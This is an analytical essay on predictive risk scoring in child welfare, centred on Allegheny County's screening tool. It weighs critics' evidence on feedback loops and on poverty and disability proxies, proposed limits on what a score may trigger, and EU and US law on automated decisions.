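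Nebraska plans to use predictive analytics for more than screening hotline reports. According to Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026), the state will build its own platform to inform decisions about intervention, placement and reunification. It also wants to identify families at higher risk "before a crisis occurs". If that means scoring families whom nobody has reported, Dare and Gambrill's answer on consent would not cover them.

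According to Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026), ACF also cautioned that the tools are no substitute for a strong workforce. Linda Spears, who heads the Child Welfare League of America, told the outlet that a model can be useful but "will not fix all of the things that contribute to poor decisionmaking".

### What would have to be true

If staff are going to decide anyway, a model's errors are a reason to reject it only when the alternative would do less harm. This is hard to dispute, but whether it supports using a particular tool depends on several facts.

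A score's value depends partly on how staff use it, so the relevant comparison is between the decisions they make with it and the ones they would have made without it. A model that outperforms screeners on past records will do little good if staff follow it when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. Trials can test this, and Grimon and Mills ran one, although it belongs to a research program that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead.

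The score forecasts removal, so it must also track danger to children closely enough to be a good guide to whom to visit, including among the kinds of families that staff used to screen out. The families that staff investigate because of a high score must, on the whole, gain more from the visit than they lose, which depends on the services that Dare and Gambrill asked about. The tool must also be better than other ways of spending the same money, such as hiring more screeners or making more short visits.

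The argument also gets weaker as a case goes on, because the investigator has met the family while the model still uses only old records. ACF therefore can't use the argument for hotline scores to justify flags during investigations, which need their own evidence. The best evidence so far is *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (2026), a randomized evaluation in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care, and agencies received fewer later reports of maltreatment.

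## The case against scoring families

People who think agencies already take too many children would interpret the Northampton County result differently. Once a child is in foster care, callers have less to report about the parents' home, whether or not the removal was justified. Placing more high-scoring children is a success only if a high score indicates danger, and critics say it mainly indicates that public agencies already have many records on the family.

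The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a legal advocacy group, has made this case in the most detail, using data and model weights that Allegheny County gave it. Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist, made an early version of the case in her 2018 book *Automating Inequality*. Lawyers who defend parents in family court, parents whom agencies investigated, and Richard Wexler, who runs the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR), have added to it. Most of these critics also object to how agencies treat poor families without software, so some of their arguments apply as much to caseworkers and checklists as to models.

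### A model of the agency's own decisions

*Family Surveillance by Algorithm*, a 2021 survey for the ACLU by Samant, Horowitz and colleagues, compares risk scores in child welfare with the ones courts use for defendants. A court's tool estimates the chance that the police will arrest someone again, not the chance that the person will commit a crime. Similarly, a model that predicts a child's removal predicts a decision by caseworkers and judges, often after a call from a hospital or school. Some of those decisions have little to do with violence. Agencies record inadequate housing for about one in ten children who enter care, so a model that predicts removal will to some extent predict bad housing.

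If an agency removes some children who were safe, the model learns to give similar families high scores. Accuracy figures don't measure this error, because developers test the model against the same kind of removals. Allegheny's AUC of 76 percent would be just as high if the agency had been consistently wrong.

A model like this can also produce the data that appear to confirm it. Suppose a county receives 1,000 reports a year from each of two neighborhoods, each about one child, and 100 of the reported children in each neighborhood are in danger. For historical reasons, staff investigate 500 randomly chosen reports from Northside and 250 from Southside. They remove every child they find in danger and no others. The county then trains a model on all 2,000 reports, using neighborhood as the only predictor and counting every child it did not remove as safe.

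| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Reported children in danger | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Investigations, first year | 500 | 250 |
| Removals, first year | 50 | 25 |
| Risk the model learns | 5 percent | 2.5 percent |
| Investigations, second year, highest scores first | 750 | 0 |
| Removals, second year | 75 | 0 |

The danger is the same in both places, but the model rates Northside as twice as risky. If the county still has staff for 750 investigations and starts with the highest scores, all 750 investigations go to Northside. A model trained on the second year's records would predict no risk in Southside, although 100 children there are in danger.

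Allegheny's developers broke this loop by training the 2018 model only on reports that staff had investigated. In the example, staff removed 10 percent of the children they investigated in each neighborhood (50 of 500 in Northside and 25 of 250 in Southside), so the model would rate the neighborhoods equally. But bias can enter in other ways. If Northside's caseworkers also removed 25 children whose families were merely poor, the rate there would be 15 percent, and the model would rate Northside 50 percent riskier than Southside. An investigation also adds to a family's file, and the model uses past contact with the agency to calculate scores. Two families with the same problems can therefore get different scores on a second call if staff investigated only one of them after the first.

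The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an audit of the Allegheny tool, warns of a feedback loop in which the tool influences the removals that its developers later use to judge it. The audit doesn't show that this has happened. It mostly covers a slightly updated version of the 2018 model, whose training records end in July 2016, a month before the county began showing scores to screeners. Those records could reflect caseworkers' habits but not the tool's influence, so the loop could start only with a version trained on later records. By 2023 the county was using a third version, but the ACLU did not have its training data.

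### What the hospital records add

The developers' best reply is that a high score also goes with something the agency doesn't decide, visits to Pittsburgh's children's hospital for abusive injuries. They published a study of hospital injuries in *JAMA Pediatrics* in August 2020. In their earlier development report, the odds ratio was 1.46, so if 20 in 1,000 children on other reports had such a visit, about 29 in 1,000 children on high-risk reports would. Allegheny County was not yet using a score when it received those reports, so the tool can't have caused the difference.

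The link with injury is much weaker than the link with removal. In the developers' test data, 47 percent of the reports that the high-risk rule would have flagged led to a removal, against 13 percent of the rest, so the odds of removal were about six times as high for a flagged report. A critic can argue that the model has mostly learned how the agency behaves, and injury data can't settle whether that is right. The developers can answer that the tool mostly scores allegations of neglect, and that a hungry or unsupervised child seldom turns up in a hospital's injury records.

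The hospital isn't wholly independent of the agency either. A doctor who is unsure whether a fracture was an accident may consider the family's history, and poorer families may rely more on the emergency room. The developers' cancer check doesn't rule this out, because the association it found, though not statistically significant, was about half as strong as the one for injuries. The hospital study is still good evidence that the score reflects more than the agency's habits, but it is much weaker evidence that a score of 20 tracks danger as closely as it tracks removal.

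### Records that stand in for poverty and disability

Eubanks argued that the Allegheny tool confuses being poor with being a bad parent. The county's files record families who get therapy or drug treatment through Medicaid, but not those who pay for it privately. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) raises the same concern, that poor families may be at a disadvantage simply because governments hold more data on them. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of how institutions abandon such tools, describes what may be a similar case in Chile. An outside audit found that the government's Childhood Alert System relied on variables tied to poverty rather than safety, and so kept sending officials into poor neighborhoods. The ministry rejected the findings.

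In Allegheny, benefit records probably do less to distinguish between reported families than this suggests, because most of those families are poor. In the ACLU's data, 97 percent of reports on Black households and 80 percent of reports on other households involved someone who had at some point been eligible for public benefits. Poverty matters more earlier, when somebody decides to call the hotline. Richer families also have fewer records, which creates false negatives. A parent whose addiction treatment is private may get a low score because the data doesn't include that treatment.

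The evidence on disability is more specific. The model in the ACLU's audit used three predictors from the county's behavioral health records, which cover people who used public services for mental illness or addiction: whether the child had any such history, whether the alleged abuser had, and how long ago a parent last used the services. In pairs of people who were identical on every predictor except the alleged abuser's history, the ACLU found that the person with that history scored zero to three points higher. Three points can move a child from 15, where the screener has full discretion, to 18, where the default is to investigate.

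The ACLU then retrained the model without certain records to see what they contributed. Removing juvenile probation records lowered the AUC from 0.739 to 0.737, as did removing every predictor based on whether someone was *ever* in a given system, such as the county jail. Removing behavioral health records, or all these groups at once, lowered it by less than 0.01. The ACLU argues that when several models are about equally accurate, keeping the one that counts psychiatric care against a family is a policy choice, and that the county made it without public debate.

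In Los Angeles County, the developers left out criminal history and ZIP codes because residents feared that the tool would entrench racial bias, but they kept using them in the Pittsburgh area. In a footnote to their 2017 report, they called one statistical cut-off for choosing predictors "rather arbitrary". They later told the Associated Press (*Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*, 2023) that the footnote referred to their exploration of over 800 variables more than five years earlier.

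The retraining results are a good reason to drop the disputed records but a weaker reason to drop the tool, because the other predictors carry much of the same information. When the tool was retrained without juvenile probation records, the share of households with such a history in the high-risk group fell by only a little over 10 percent, so most of them presumably stayed in it. To justify abandoning the tool, critics would need to show that screeners do better without it.

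The county defends its use of disability data. It told the Associated Press (*Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny*, 2023) that the data "is predictive of the outcomes" and that parents with disabilities may need more support. It also said it had sometimes removed such data when updating the model. Putnam-Hornstein told ABA Journal (*Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*) that she knew of no risk assessment tool, on a computer or on paper, that ignored parents' mental health and substance use. That is a fair answer to proposals to replace the model with a checklist. Samant and colleagues themselves note that a sample Structured Decision Making form from California asks about a caregiver's arrests.

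But the outcome being predicted is removal, so calling these records "predictive" means that agencies have tended to remove the children of parents who have them. According to a 2012 federal report, parents with psychiatric or intellectual disabilities lost custody as much as 80 percent of the time. Traci LaLiberte, who studies disability and child welfare at the University of Minnesota, told the Associated Press that there is no evidence that people with disabilities harm their children at higher rates. She thinks agencies should judge parents by what they do, not by traits they can't change.

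Robyn Powell, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, argues that the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids this kind of screening. Federal rules under the act bar eligibility criteria that tend to exclude disabled people from a public service, unless the criteria are necessary. It's unclear whether these rules cover a tool that selects families for an investigation they don't want. If they do, the county would struggle to prove that it needs records whose removal barely changes the model's accuracy.

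### A past that parents can't change or check

Some risk scores use predictors that never expire. Allegheny's model has counted whether a parent was ever in the county jail, regardless of the charge or whether a conviction followed. Charity Chandler-Cole, who sits on Los Angeles County's commission for children and families, told the Associated Press that she went into foster care as a teenager after an arrest for shoplifting underwear for her younger sister. Years later, social workers came to her apartment because of a false report that someone had thrown a grand piano at her nephew, though she did not own one. She thinks the county's model could count her time in foster care, her juvenile record and the false report against her. Wendy Garen, a fellow commissioner, disagrees about old records and argues that "more is better".

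A model that counts past reports could give the piano story the same weight as a true report, whereas a screener who read it might well discount it. Screeners without a model do read old files too, though, and parents can't contest a screener's hunch.

Parents and their lawyers also have little chance of finding a mistake. The ACLU told the ABA Journal that it knew of no agency that gives the score to parents under investigation or to their lawyers, and New York City does not tell families when its model has flagged them. In *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WHYY in April 2022, the Pittsburgh family lawyer Robin Frank said she worried about fighting something she couldn't see. Wexler complains that agencies list the predictors without their weights, which is unfair to Allegheny because it gave the ACLU the weights for several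 versions. Some agencies, however, know little about their own tools. The head of Los Angeles County's child welfare agency said his staff lacked the expertise to understand how its model worked. Larimer County in Colorado said it did not know which variables its tool used, because the developers held that information. A county that doesn't know the variables can't explain a high score to a parent or notice that the score rests on a clerical error.

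Putnam-Hornstein answers that the tool is "advisory only" and that a caseworker and a supervisor consider the score alongside much else. This is true of most scores in Allegheny but understates the force of the high-risk protocol. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says on its page that calls with the highest scores "must be investigated", which is stricter than the current rule.

### More families under watch

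Wexler's deeper objection is to the purpose of the score. He argues that agencies needlessly take children from parents whose main problem is poverty or drug use, and that a better way of picking families to investigate makes a harmful system more efficient. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites researchers who similarly argue that scoring individual families diverts attention from the social and structural problems that bring poor families to public agencies' notice. Samant and colleagues note that a tool can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and ask whether that money would do more good as direct help.

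There is little sign so far that the Allegheny tool has led to more investigations, as some feared. Putnam-Hornstein said in 2021 that the overall share of reports screened in had "remained totally flat" since the launch. But that share could stay flat even if staff were investigating different families.

The critics have a stronger case when they warn that scoring will spread. Dare and Gambrill's ethical review relied on the county scoring a family only after someone had called the hotline. In 2020 the county launched Hello Baby, which uses a separate model to sort newborns into three tiers by their chance of entering foster care before age three. Parents in the top tier get a visit from a social worker and a family specialist, who offer services that the parents can refuse. The staff must by law report any maltreatment they see, so accepting help can make a report more likely, as the county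 acknowledges.

If agencies abandoned scores, somebody would still have to choose which calls to act on. NCCPR (2026) describes an experiment in which more than 400 caseworkers in Poland read a summary of a case, written in either a professional's voice or a family member's. The facts were identical, but those who read the professional's version reached more negative conclusions about the family. Wexler cites this as evidence against the agencies, and it does suggest that official files make families look worse than they are. That slant could affect both a model trained on the files and a screener who reads them without a model.

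### The Hackney case and the Justice Department

In the fall of 2022, several people filed civil rights complaints about the Allegheny tool with the US Justice Department. Frank filed one for Andrew and Lauren Hackney, a couple with intellectual disabilities, and filed or helped with two more for families with a history of mental illness or addiction.

In October 2021 the Hackneys took their seven-month-old daughter to a Pittsburgh hospital because she was refusing her bottle, and doctors treated her for dehydration and malnutrition. *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby* (Ward, 2024) describes what the couple allege happened next. On November 10 the state hotline passed on a report that both parents had intellectual disabilities and were struggling to feed the baby often enough. A caseworker visited five days later. On November 17 a supervisor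 applied for emergency custody, and the next day the agency took the baby into foster care. The couple say the caseworker misunderstood them and wrote down two or three feedings a day when the household was sharing six to nine.

According to Frank, the Hackneys asked their caseworker how to get their daughter back, and the caseworker replied, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." If so, the score had reached someone who was not supposed to see it. There is no other public evidence that a score played a part, and the county has not disclosed whether the family had one. The agency might well have investigated a report about a malnourished baby without one. The lawsuit, as Ward describes it, blames caseworkers' assumptions about disability.

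In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that the Justice Department's civil rights lawyers had been scrutinizing the tool. Two people said the lawyers had urged them to file complaints and had cited the news agency's reporting. The county said then that it had not heard from the department. Frank told the ABA Journal that a formal investigation opened that February, and the Associated Press reported in March that the lawyers planned to interview the Hackneys. The department declined to comment. No finding, settlement or decision to close the case is public. Wexler wrote in April 2026 that he did not know whether the investigation was continuing but doubted it.

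In January 2024 a family court judge let the county seek a permanent placement for the girl with her foster parents. The Hackneys then sued the county, two caseworkers and their supervisors for disability discrimination. A federal judge has since refused to dismiss the suit, NCCPR reported in April 2026. A trial may finally show whether the family had a score and who saw it.

### How Allegheny has answered

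The county has engaged with its critics more than most agencies have. It let Eubanks visit, gave the ACLU its data, and commissioned outside evaluations. In January 2018 it published a reply to Eubanks. On its website, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services introduces the reply by saying that her account has "numerous inaccuracies". In May 2022 the county replied to an Associated Press story on racial disparities in the tool's recommendations. It also links to a post in which the Carnegie Mellon University researchers who produced the disparity figures corrected the story's account of their work.

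The county defends the tool largely by citing limits on its role. Hotline workers make the decision and can override the tool, a different social worker carries out the investigation, and the tool uses only data that social workers can already see. These limits are a good answer to the charge that a computer takes children away, but they don't address the proxy problem, because a person who weighs a misleading score carefully may still be misled. The ACLU asked the county for comment on its audit in January and February 2023 and had received none when it published.

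### Agencies that dropped their tools

Oregon's Department of Human Services modeled its Safety at Screening Tool on Allegheny's, but Oregon's model used the child's race as a predictor and then applied a "fairness correction" to reduce racial bias. The state dropped the tool in June 2022, citing equity concerns, and its hotline moved to the Structured Decision Making checklist, which also scores families. The decision came about two months after the Associated Press published its investigation of Allegheny, so it is hard to know how much Oregon was responding to evidence about its own tool and how much to the publicity.

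California asked Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein for preliminary work on a model but did not adopt one statewide. Its reasons are less well documented than Oregon's, so the decision is weak evidence for either side. Los Angeles County meanwhile went ahead with a tool by the same developers.

Illinois stopped using Rapid Safety Feedback in 2017 because "it didn't seem to be predicting much", according to a press account that Samant and colleagues quote. The tool, a product of the contractor Eckerd Connects, picks out open cases for closer review. In December 2017, the *Chicago Tribune* reported that it had given more than 4,100 children at least a 90 percent chance of death or serious injury within two years. If those figures had been right, about 3,700 of the children would have died or been seriously injured. The tool had also failed to flag some children who did die.

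The Illinois failure is a problem for the critics as well as for the industry. The tool was designed to predict deaths and serious injuries directly, as critics of proxy targets would prefer, but these are so rare that a model has few examples to learn from. Removals are common enough to predict, but they are the agency's own decisions rather than direct measures of harm. A developer can reduce this weakness by checking a removal score against injuries, as Allegheny's did, but can't eliminate it.

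Alaska, Louisiana, Ohio and Oklahoma also stopped using the Eckerd tool. Ohio and Oklahoma are now among the ten winners of 2026 federal grants for predictive analytics.

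## The case for limiting what a score may trigger

Some people accept much of the criticism of risk scores but still want screeners to have them. They think a score should be able to direct staff's attention to a family but should not by itself justify coercive action. Some agencies already follow parts of this view. Allegheny County keeps the score from investigators and judges, and Douglas County's teams discuss a report before they open the score. Other limits come from privacy law and civil liberties groups.

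The words "by itself" are ambiguous, because an investigation is coercive and most of the tools help decide whether to start one. On a strict reading, a score of 20 may prompt staff to review a report again, but they may investigate only if the allegation and the file justify it without the score. On a looser reading, the score may be the deciding reason to investigate a borderline report but may not influence anything afterwards. Allegheny's high-risk protocol, which makes investigation the default, fits only the looser reading.

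### Why a harsher action needs better evidence

Part of the argument is about the cost of mistakes. Let p be the chance that a family has the problem an action is meant to fix, B the good the action does if they have it, and C the harm it does if they don't. Acting does more good than harm on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

The minimum p therefore rises with the harm of a mistake. The ratios in this table are invented, since nobody has measured them.

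| Action | Harm if wrong, relative to benefit if right | Minimum chance |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor rereads the file | 1 to 50 | 2 percent |
| Investigation | 1 to 4 | 20 percent |
| Removal | 3 to 2 | 60 percent |

In Douglas County, a child who scored 20 had a 35 percent chance of entering care within two years. With these ratios, a 35 percent chance would justify an investigation but not a removal. But if visits did half as much good, the minimum for an investigation would rise to 33 percent, and a score of 20 would only just pass. The 35 percent is also the chance of removal, while the formula requires the chance that the child is in danger.

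Most people who want limits would oppose taking children on a score alone, even if the model were right 90 percent of the time and the harm it prevented outweighed the harm from its errors. They would object because parents can't answer a statistical resemblance to other families the way they can answer a claim of fact. American law treats some tips to the police in a similar way. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the Supreme Court held that an anonymous call saying a young man had a gun did not justify stopping and frisking him. Officers could investigate the tip, but they needed to see something for themselves before they used force.

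### Using the score at one decision only

Under this limit, only screeners see the score. An investigator already reads the family's history, so if she also sees a number calculated from that history, she may count the same facts twice. She may also interpret an untidy flat differently if she knows the family scored 19.

The limit is hard to maintain. Investigators know that the county uses a tool and can guess why some thin allegations reach them. If the Hackneys' lawyer is right, a label from the tool has already reached one caseworker. There is also pressure within the agency to use the score more widely. In 2019 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services considered letting the score replace the risk assessment that the state requires during an investigation, though it acknowledged that wider use risked "reinforcing our own system behavior".

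The best argument against the barrier is that it may withhold useful information from investigators, since seeing the score may have helped Northampton County's supervisors protect children.

Keeping the score out of court can also keep it from the family. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects that Allegheny resisted when a judge asked to see a family's score. The county said it did not want the number to influence the case. EFF infers that the county thinks its scores are too unreliable for a judge but good enough for choosing families to investigate. The inference is weak, because evidence can be good enough to decide where to look and still be unfit to prove anything, as with the anonymous call. But EFF has a point about secrecy. If the score helped to start the case, the family has an interest in knowing it. A one-way rule could let the parents' lawyer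 see the score and challenge its role, but bar the agency from offering it as evidence.

### Offering help, or a second look

Under a stricter limit, a high score may trigger only an offer of help that the parents can refuse, while staff judge the allegation separately. A family that scored high by mistake then loses very little.

Allegheny County's experience gives some support for such limits. According to its Department of Human Services, one reason staff often declined to follow the high-risk protocol was that many of the children were older and the allegations did not strike screeners as abuse or neglect. The children scored high because of long histories with the agency, and hospital records suggested that they faced a higher risk of serious injury, including self-inflicted injury. The department concluded that it should look for ways to steer them to services outside child protection.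 An investigation can therefore be a poor response even when a high score is right about the risk.

The weakness of letting a score trigger only offers of help is that help from a child welfare agency is rarely free of pressure. Hello Baby's staff, for example, must report maltreatment. An agency could pay an independent clinic or charity to make the offer and promise not to record refusals, but the provider's staff would probably have to report maltreatment too. A parent who is hurting a child also has the most reason to refuse, so this limit protects that child only if the allegation alone is enough to send an investigator.

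New York City uses its score to select open investigations for review. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* describes a 279-variable model that the Administration for Children's Services (ACS), the city's child welfare agency, trained on cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. ACS opens tens of thousands of investigations a year and can review only 200 or 300 cases a month. When the model flags a case, staff make every decision about the family. A senior specialist may call a meeting with the investigators and tell them to interview relatives or consult the agency's lawyers.

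An internal audit acknowledged that the model's predictions about flagged cases were more likely to be wrong than right, because severe harm is so rare. Such mistakes are tolerable if each one only takes up a few hours of a specialist's time, but much less so if the review itself makes removal more likely. Close reviews tend to find some problem, and no one reviews low-scoring cases as closely to see whether the agency is intervening too much.

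ACS has not studied whether the reviews change what happens to families. Its spokesperson, Marisa Kaufman, told The Markup that designing an experiment to test this wasn't feasible. That is hard to accept because Northampton County ran a randomized evaluation of a similar idea. ACS could also compare cases just above the threshold with cases just below it, without an experiment.

### Writing down a judgment before seeing the score

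People who see a number first tend to adjust their own estimate towards it. If screeners have to record a provisional decision before the score appears, the score can't influence that decision. Douglas County's teams already form a view before seeing the score, and a written record would make the practice easier to check.

Recording each screener's decision before and after they see the score would also show which decisions the score changes. Suppose screeners handle 1,000 reports and switch from "screen out" to "investigate" in 60 of them after seeing the score. The agency could follow those 60 families and count how many of the visits were useful. Without the first decision on record, it could not tell which families to follow.

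This limit adds little burden, but its main weakness is that busy staff can turn it into a formality. A screener may enter "undecided" every time, or learn that a supervisor asks questions whenever the first entry and the score disagree. The rule also does not correct a misleading score. It shows when somebody changed their mind, but the agency still has to find out whether the change was for the better.

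### Never closing a case on a low score alone

A low score may mean only that the agency has few records on a family. A rule against closing a case because of a low score ensures that someone still reads the allegation.

But if a high score can add investigations and a low score can never remove any, the tool can only increase the number of families under investigation, unless staff cut back elsewhere. That would defeat the developers' aim of sparing low-risk families a visit. A sensible compromise would let a low score support a decision to screen out a report, provided that a person has first read the allegation and found nothing that suggests present danger. Allegheny's low-risk protocol is close to this, since a human still reviews the report, but its default favors closing the case.

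### Removing a child only on facts that stand without the score

This limit has the strongest reasoning behind it. A 35 percent chance of removal over two years, spread evenly, is about a 1 in 2,000 chance on any one day. Removals cluster soon after a report, so the chance in the first days will be higher, but even twenty times the average would be about 1 percent, which is too low to count as imminent danger.

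A court could cross out every mention of the score in the agency's petition and ask whether the remaining facts meet the legal standard. American judges already do something like this with search warrants. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), if police knowingly or recklessly put a false statement in a warrant application, the judge sets it aside and asks whether the rest would have justified the warrant.

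Crossing out the score doesn't remove its influence on what the investigator wrote, so a petition can pass the test for the wrong reasons. An investigator who sees a high score and believes the family is dangerous may look harder, notice more and describe the family more harshly. The resulting petition for neglect can fill several pages with dirty dishes, missed appointments and a mother's "hostile attitude" without mentioning the score. The test therefore works best alongside a rule that investigators never see the score.

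### Telling families and letting them object

ACS keeps its flags even from its own caseworkers, and EFF argues that families can't contest a flag they don't know about. This matters in practice because the records contain mistakes. In an early survey, nearly three-quarters of Allegheny's screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11 percent said they frequently did, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. The screeners may have been wrong about some of these scores, but the department acknowledges that its software sometimes fails to link two records of the same person. The department added a way for staff to report scores that looked wrong. Parents know best whether a jail record is theirs, but they can't report an error because they don't see the score.

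Notifying families has its own risks. If an agency wrote to every family named in a report it had screened out, the letters would frighten many of them for no benefit and could help an abusive parent work out who made the call. The agency could avoid most of these risks by notifying parents only after they know they are under investigation, and by leaving the current allegation out of the explanation.

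A parent may also have trouble contesting a score. Parents can correct a factual error, such as a wrong date of birth or a report about a different family, but they can't easily show that a prediction is wrong, because a 35 percent chance is consistent with either outcome. The most useful right may be to have a person reconsider the decision to investigate using the corrected facts, but the investigator has usually been inside the home by then.

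### One family under these limits

Suppose a school nurse calls about a nine-year-old boy who keeps arriving hungry and in the same clothes. He has a four-year-old sister and says his mother sleeps all day. According to the county's records, the mother spent part of her teens in foster care, the father was in jail last year, and the household has been reported five times before. The score is 19, so in Allegheny the default would be to investigate.

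Under the limits, the screener first records her view without seeing the score. She finds the allegation thin and would screen it out and tell the nurse about a food program. Then she opens the score. Because it is 19, the report goes to a supervisor, who reads all five old reports. Four came from the father's sister during a custody dispute and contain nothing specific. In the fifth, two months old, a neighbor said the children were alone overnight, and staff screened it out for lack of detail. The supervisor decides that the neighbor's and nurse's allegations, if true, would together amount to neglect under state law. She writes down that reason, which doesn't depend on the score, and opens an investigation.

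She would probably not have read the old reports without the score. The score therefore caused the investigation but did not justify it, and the strict reading allows this. If all five reports had come from the custody dispute, she would have had no reason left to investigate, and the family would have received at most an offer of help.

The investigator receives both allegations but not the score. He finds food in the kitchen and two healthy children. The mother works nights at a warehouse, and her cousin sleeps in the flat when she is out, which the neighbor hadn't known. He offers help with childcare. She turns it down because she doesn't want the county in her home, and he closes the case without holding the refusal against her. If he had found the four-year-old alone beside a lit stove and been unable to reach any adult, he could have used the emergency power, even if the family had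 scored 2.

Two weeks later the mother gets a letter with the score, the main reasons for it and the records it came from. She sees that the jail stay belongs to another man with the father's name. The county corrects the record and the score falls to 15, below the level that sends a report to a supervisor. The correction may help her the next time somebody calls, but it can't undo the visit, and the investigation is now part of the history the county will use to calculate her next score.

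Now suppose the nurse makes the same call about a family that has just moved from another state. The county has no records of the family, and the score is 3. Nobody may close the case based on that score, so the screener reads the nurse's account and again judges it thin. But nothing sends this report to a supervisor, and the old reports are in another state's files, so the limits won't help the children if they are in danger.

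### Which of these limits are law

The best-known legal limit is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions authorized by a national law with suitable safeguards. Tighter conditions apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records.

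In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign every decision. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain a score it hadn't calculated, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, would have no duty to do so.

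The ruling concerned credit, so applying it to child protection is an inference, though a fairly natural one. If an outside company scored families for a European agency and staff nearly always investigated the high scorers, the company could be making automated decisions in the court's sense. If staff often disagreed with the score, the agency could argue that they did not draw strongly on it. Either way, a national law could authorize the tool, so Article 22 requires safeguards rather than banning such tools.

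The EU's AI Act offers limited help. Apart from its bans, its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists in an annex. The list covers tools that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, and tools that police use to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime. It does not name child protection, and choosing families to investigate is not obviously a decision about eligibility for a service. Where the duties do apply, the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard its output and must know about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information shows it is wrong. The National Law Review reports that an amendment delayed the duties for systems on the list from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU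 AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The act's ban on social scoring, which has applied since February 2025, may matter more. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban give the example of an authority that profiles families to find children at risk, drawing on parents' mental health, unemployment and behavior in unrelated settings, and then removes children even over minor lapses such as missed doctor's appointments. That is an extreme case, and a tool that only helps screeners sort reports would be much easier to defend. The guidelines don't bind courts, but they show that the Commission thinks removing children on the basis of a score can be unlawful.

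In the United States, the clearest federal rule concerns disability. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule, effective that July, under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which bars disability discrimination by organizations that receive federal money, including nearly every child welfare agency. The rule forbids decisions based on speculation, stereotypes or generalizations that a parent can't safely care for a child because of a disability, and it requires individualized assessments. Texas and other states sued to overturn it, mainly because of other provisions.

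The rule does not ban risk scores, but it is hard to reconcile with a model that raises a parent's score because of past psychiatric care, since a statistical weight is a generalization about a group. The county could answer that the score only prompts a visit, in which a caseworker assesses the parent individually. The rule plainly restricts decisions to remove a child, but a court would have to settle whether it also restricts decisions to investigate.

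Colorado, where Douglas and Larimer Counties have used risk scores, replaced its 2024 AI act on May 14, 2026, when Governor Jared Polis signed a new law on automated decisions. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the new law drops the earlier requirements to manage risks and assess impacts, and relies on notices and individual rights. The law applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, although the firm warned that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's x.AI could delay it.

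Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) contains one of the better definitions of human review. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, have access to the main factors behind the output and to relevant primary evidence, and not "default to the system output". A supervisor who investigated a family only because the protocol made that the default would fail this test. After an adverse outcome, people can ask for such a review and have incorrect data corrected, but the bill gives them no right to have a score or prediction corrected. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties.

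Draft rules go further on explanation. Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require an organization to disclose a score that was a principal reason for an adverse outcome and identify the personal data behind it. One example is a tenant who pays a higher deposit because of a risk score of 82 out of 100. An organization that couldn't explain how its tool influenced the decision would be breaking the law. The department's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for October 26, 2026.

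These protections probably wouldn't help a parent in Douglas County who is under investigation, because the law doesn't appear to cover investigations. It covers decisions about access to opportunities and services such as jobs, housing, insurance and "essential government services". An adverse outcome denies or restricts an opportunity or service, or offers it on worse terms. A family under investigation has not been refused anything. The law could therefore give rights to a family that missed out on voluntary help because its score was too low, but not to a family investigated because its score was high.

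New York's proposed Digital Fairness Act comes closer to what critics want. According to The Markup, it would require government agencies to undergo a civil rights audit before using an automated decision tool, tell people when they have used one on them, and let them contest the decision. The New York Civil Liberties Union supports the bill. For now, New York City only requires its agencies to list their tools in yearly reports, and ACS mentioned its model briefly in them. Lawyers who defend parents against ACS told The Markup they had never heard of the model.

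### Green's objection to human oversight

Many of these limits depend on a person catching the model's mistakes. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues against relying on this. Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight, including Article 22. The evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies ask of them, so the policies make faulty tools look acceptable without fixing them. An agency that would struggle to defend its model can point to the person in charge of the decision, and that person can be blamed when a tool somebody else chose goes wrong.

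He illustrates this with *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider a defendant's risk score at sentencing, partly because the trial judge said he would have given the same sentence without it. But either the score made no difference and there was no reason to use it, or it did and the judge's assurance was false. The same objection could apply to a child's removal that would supposedly have happened without the score.

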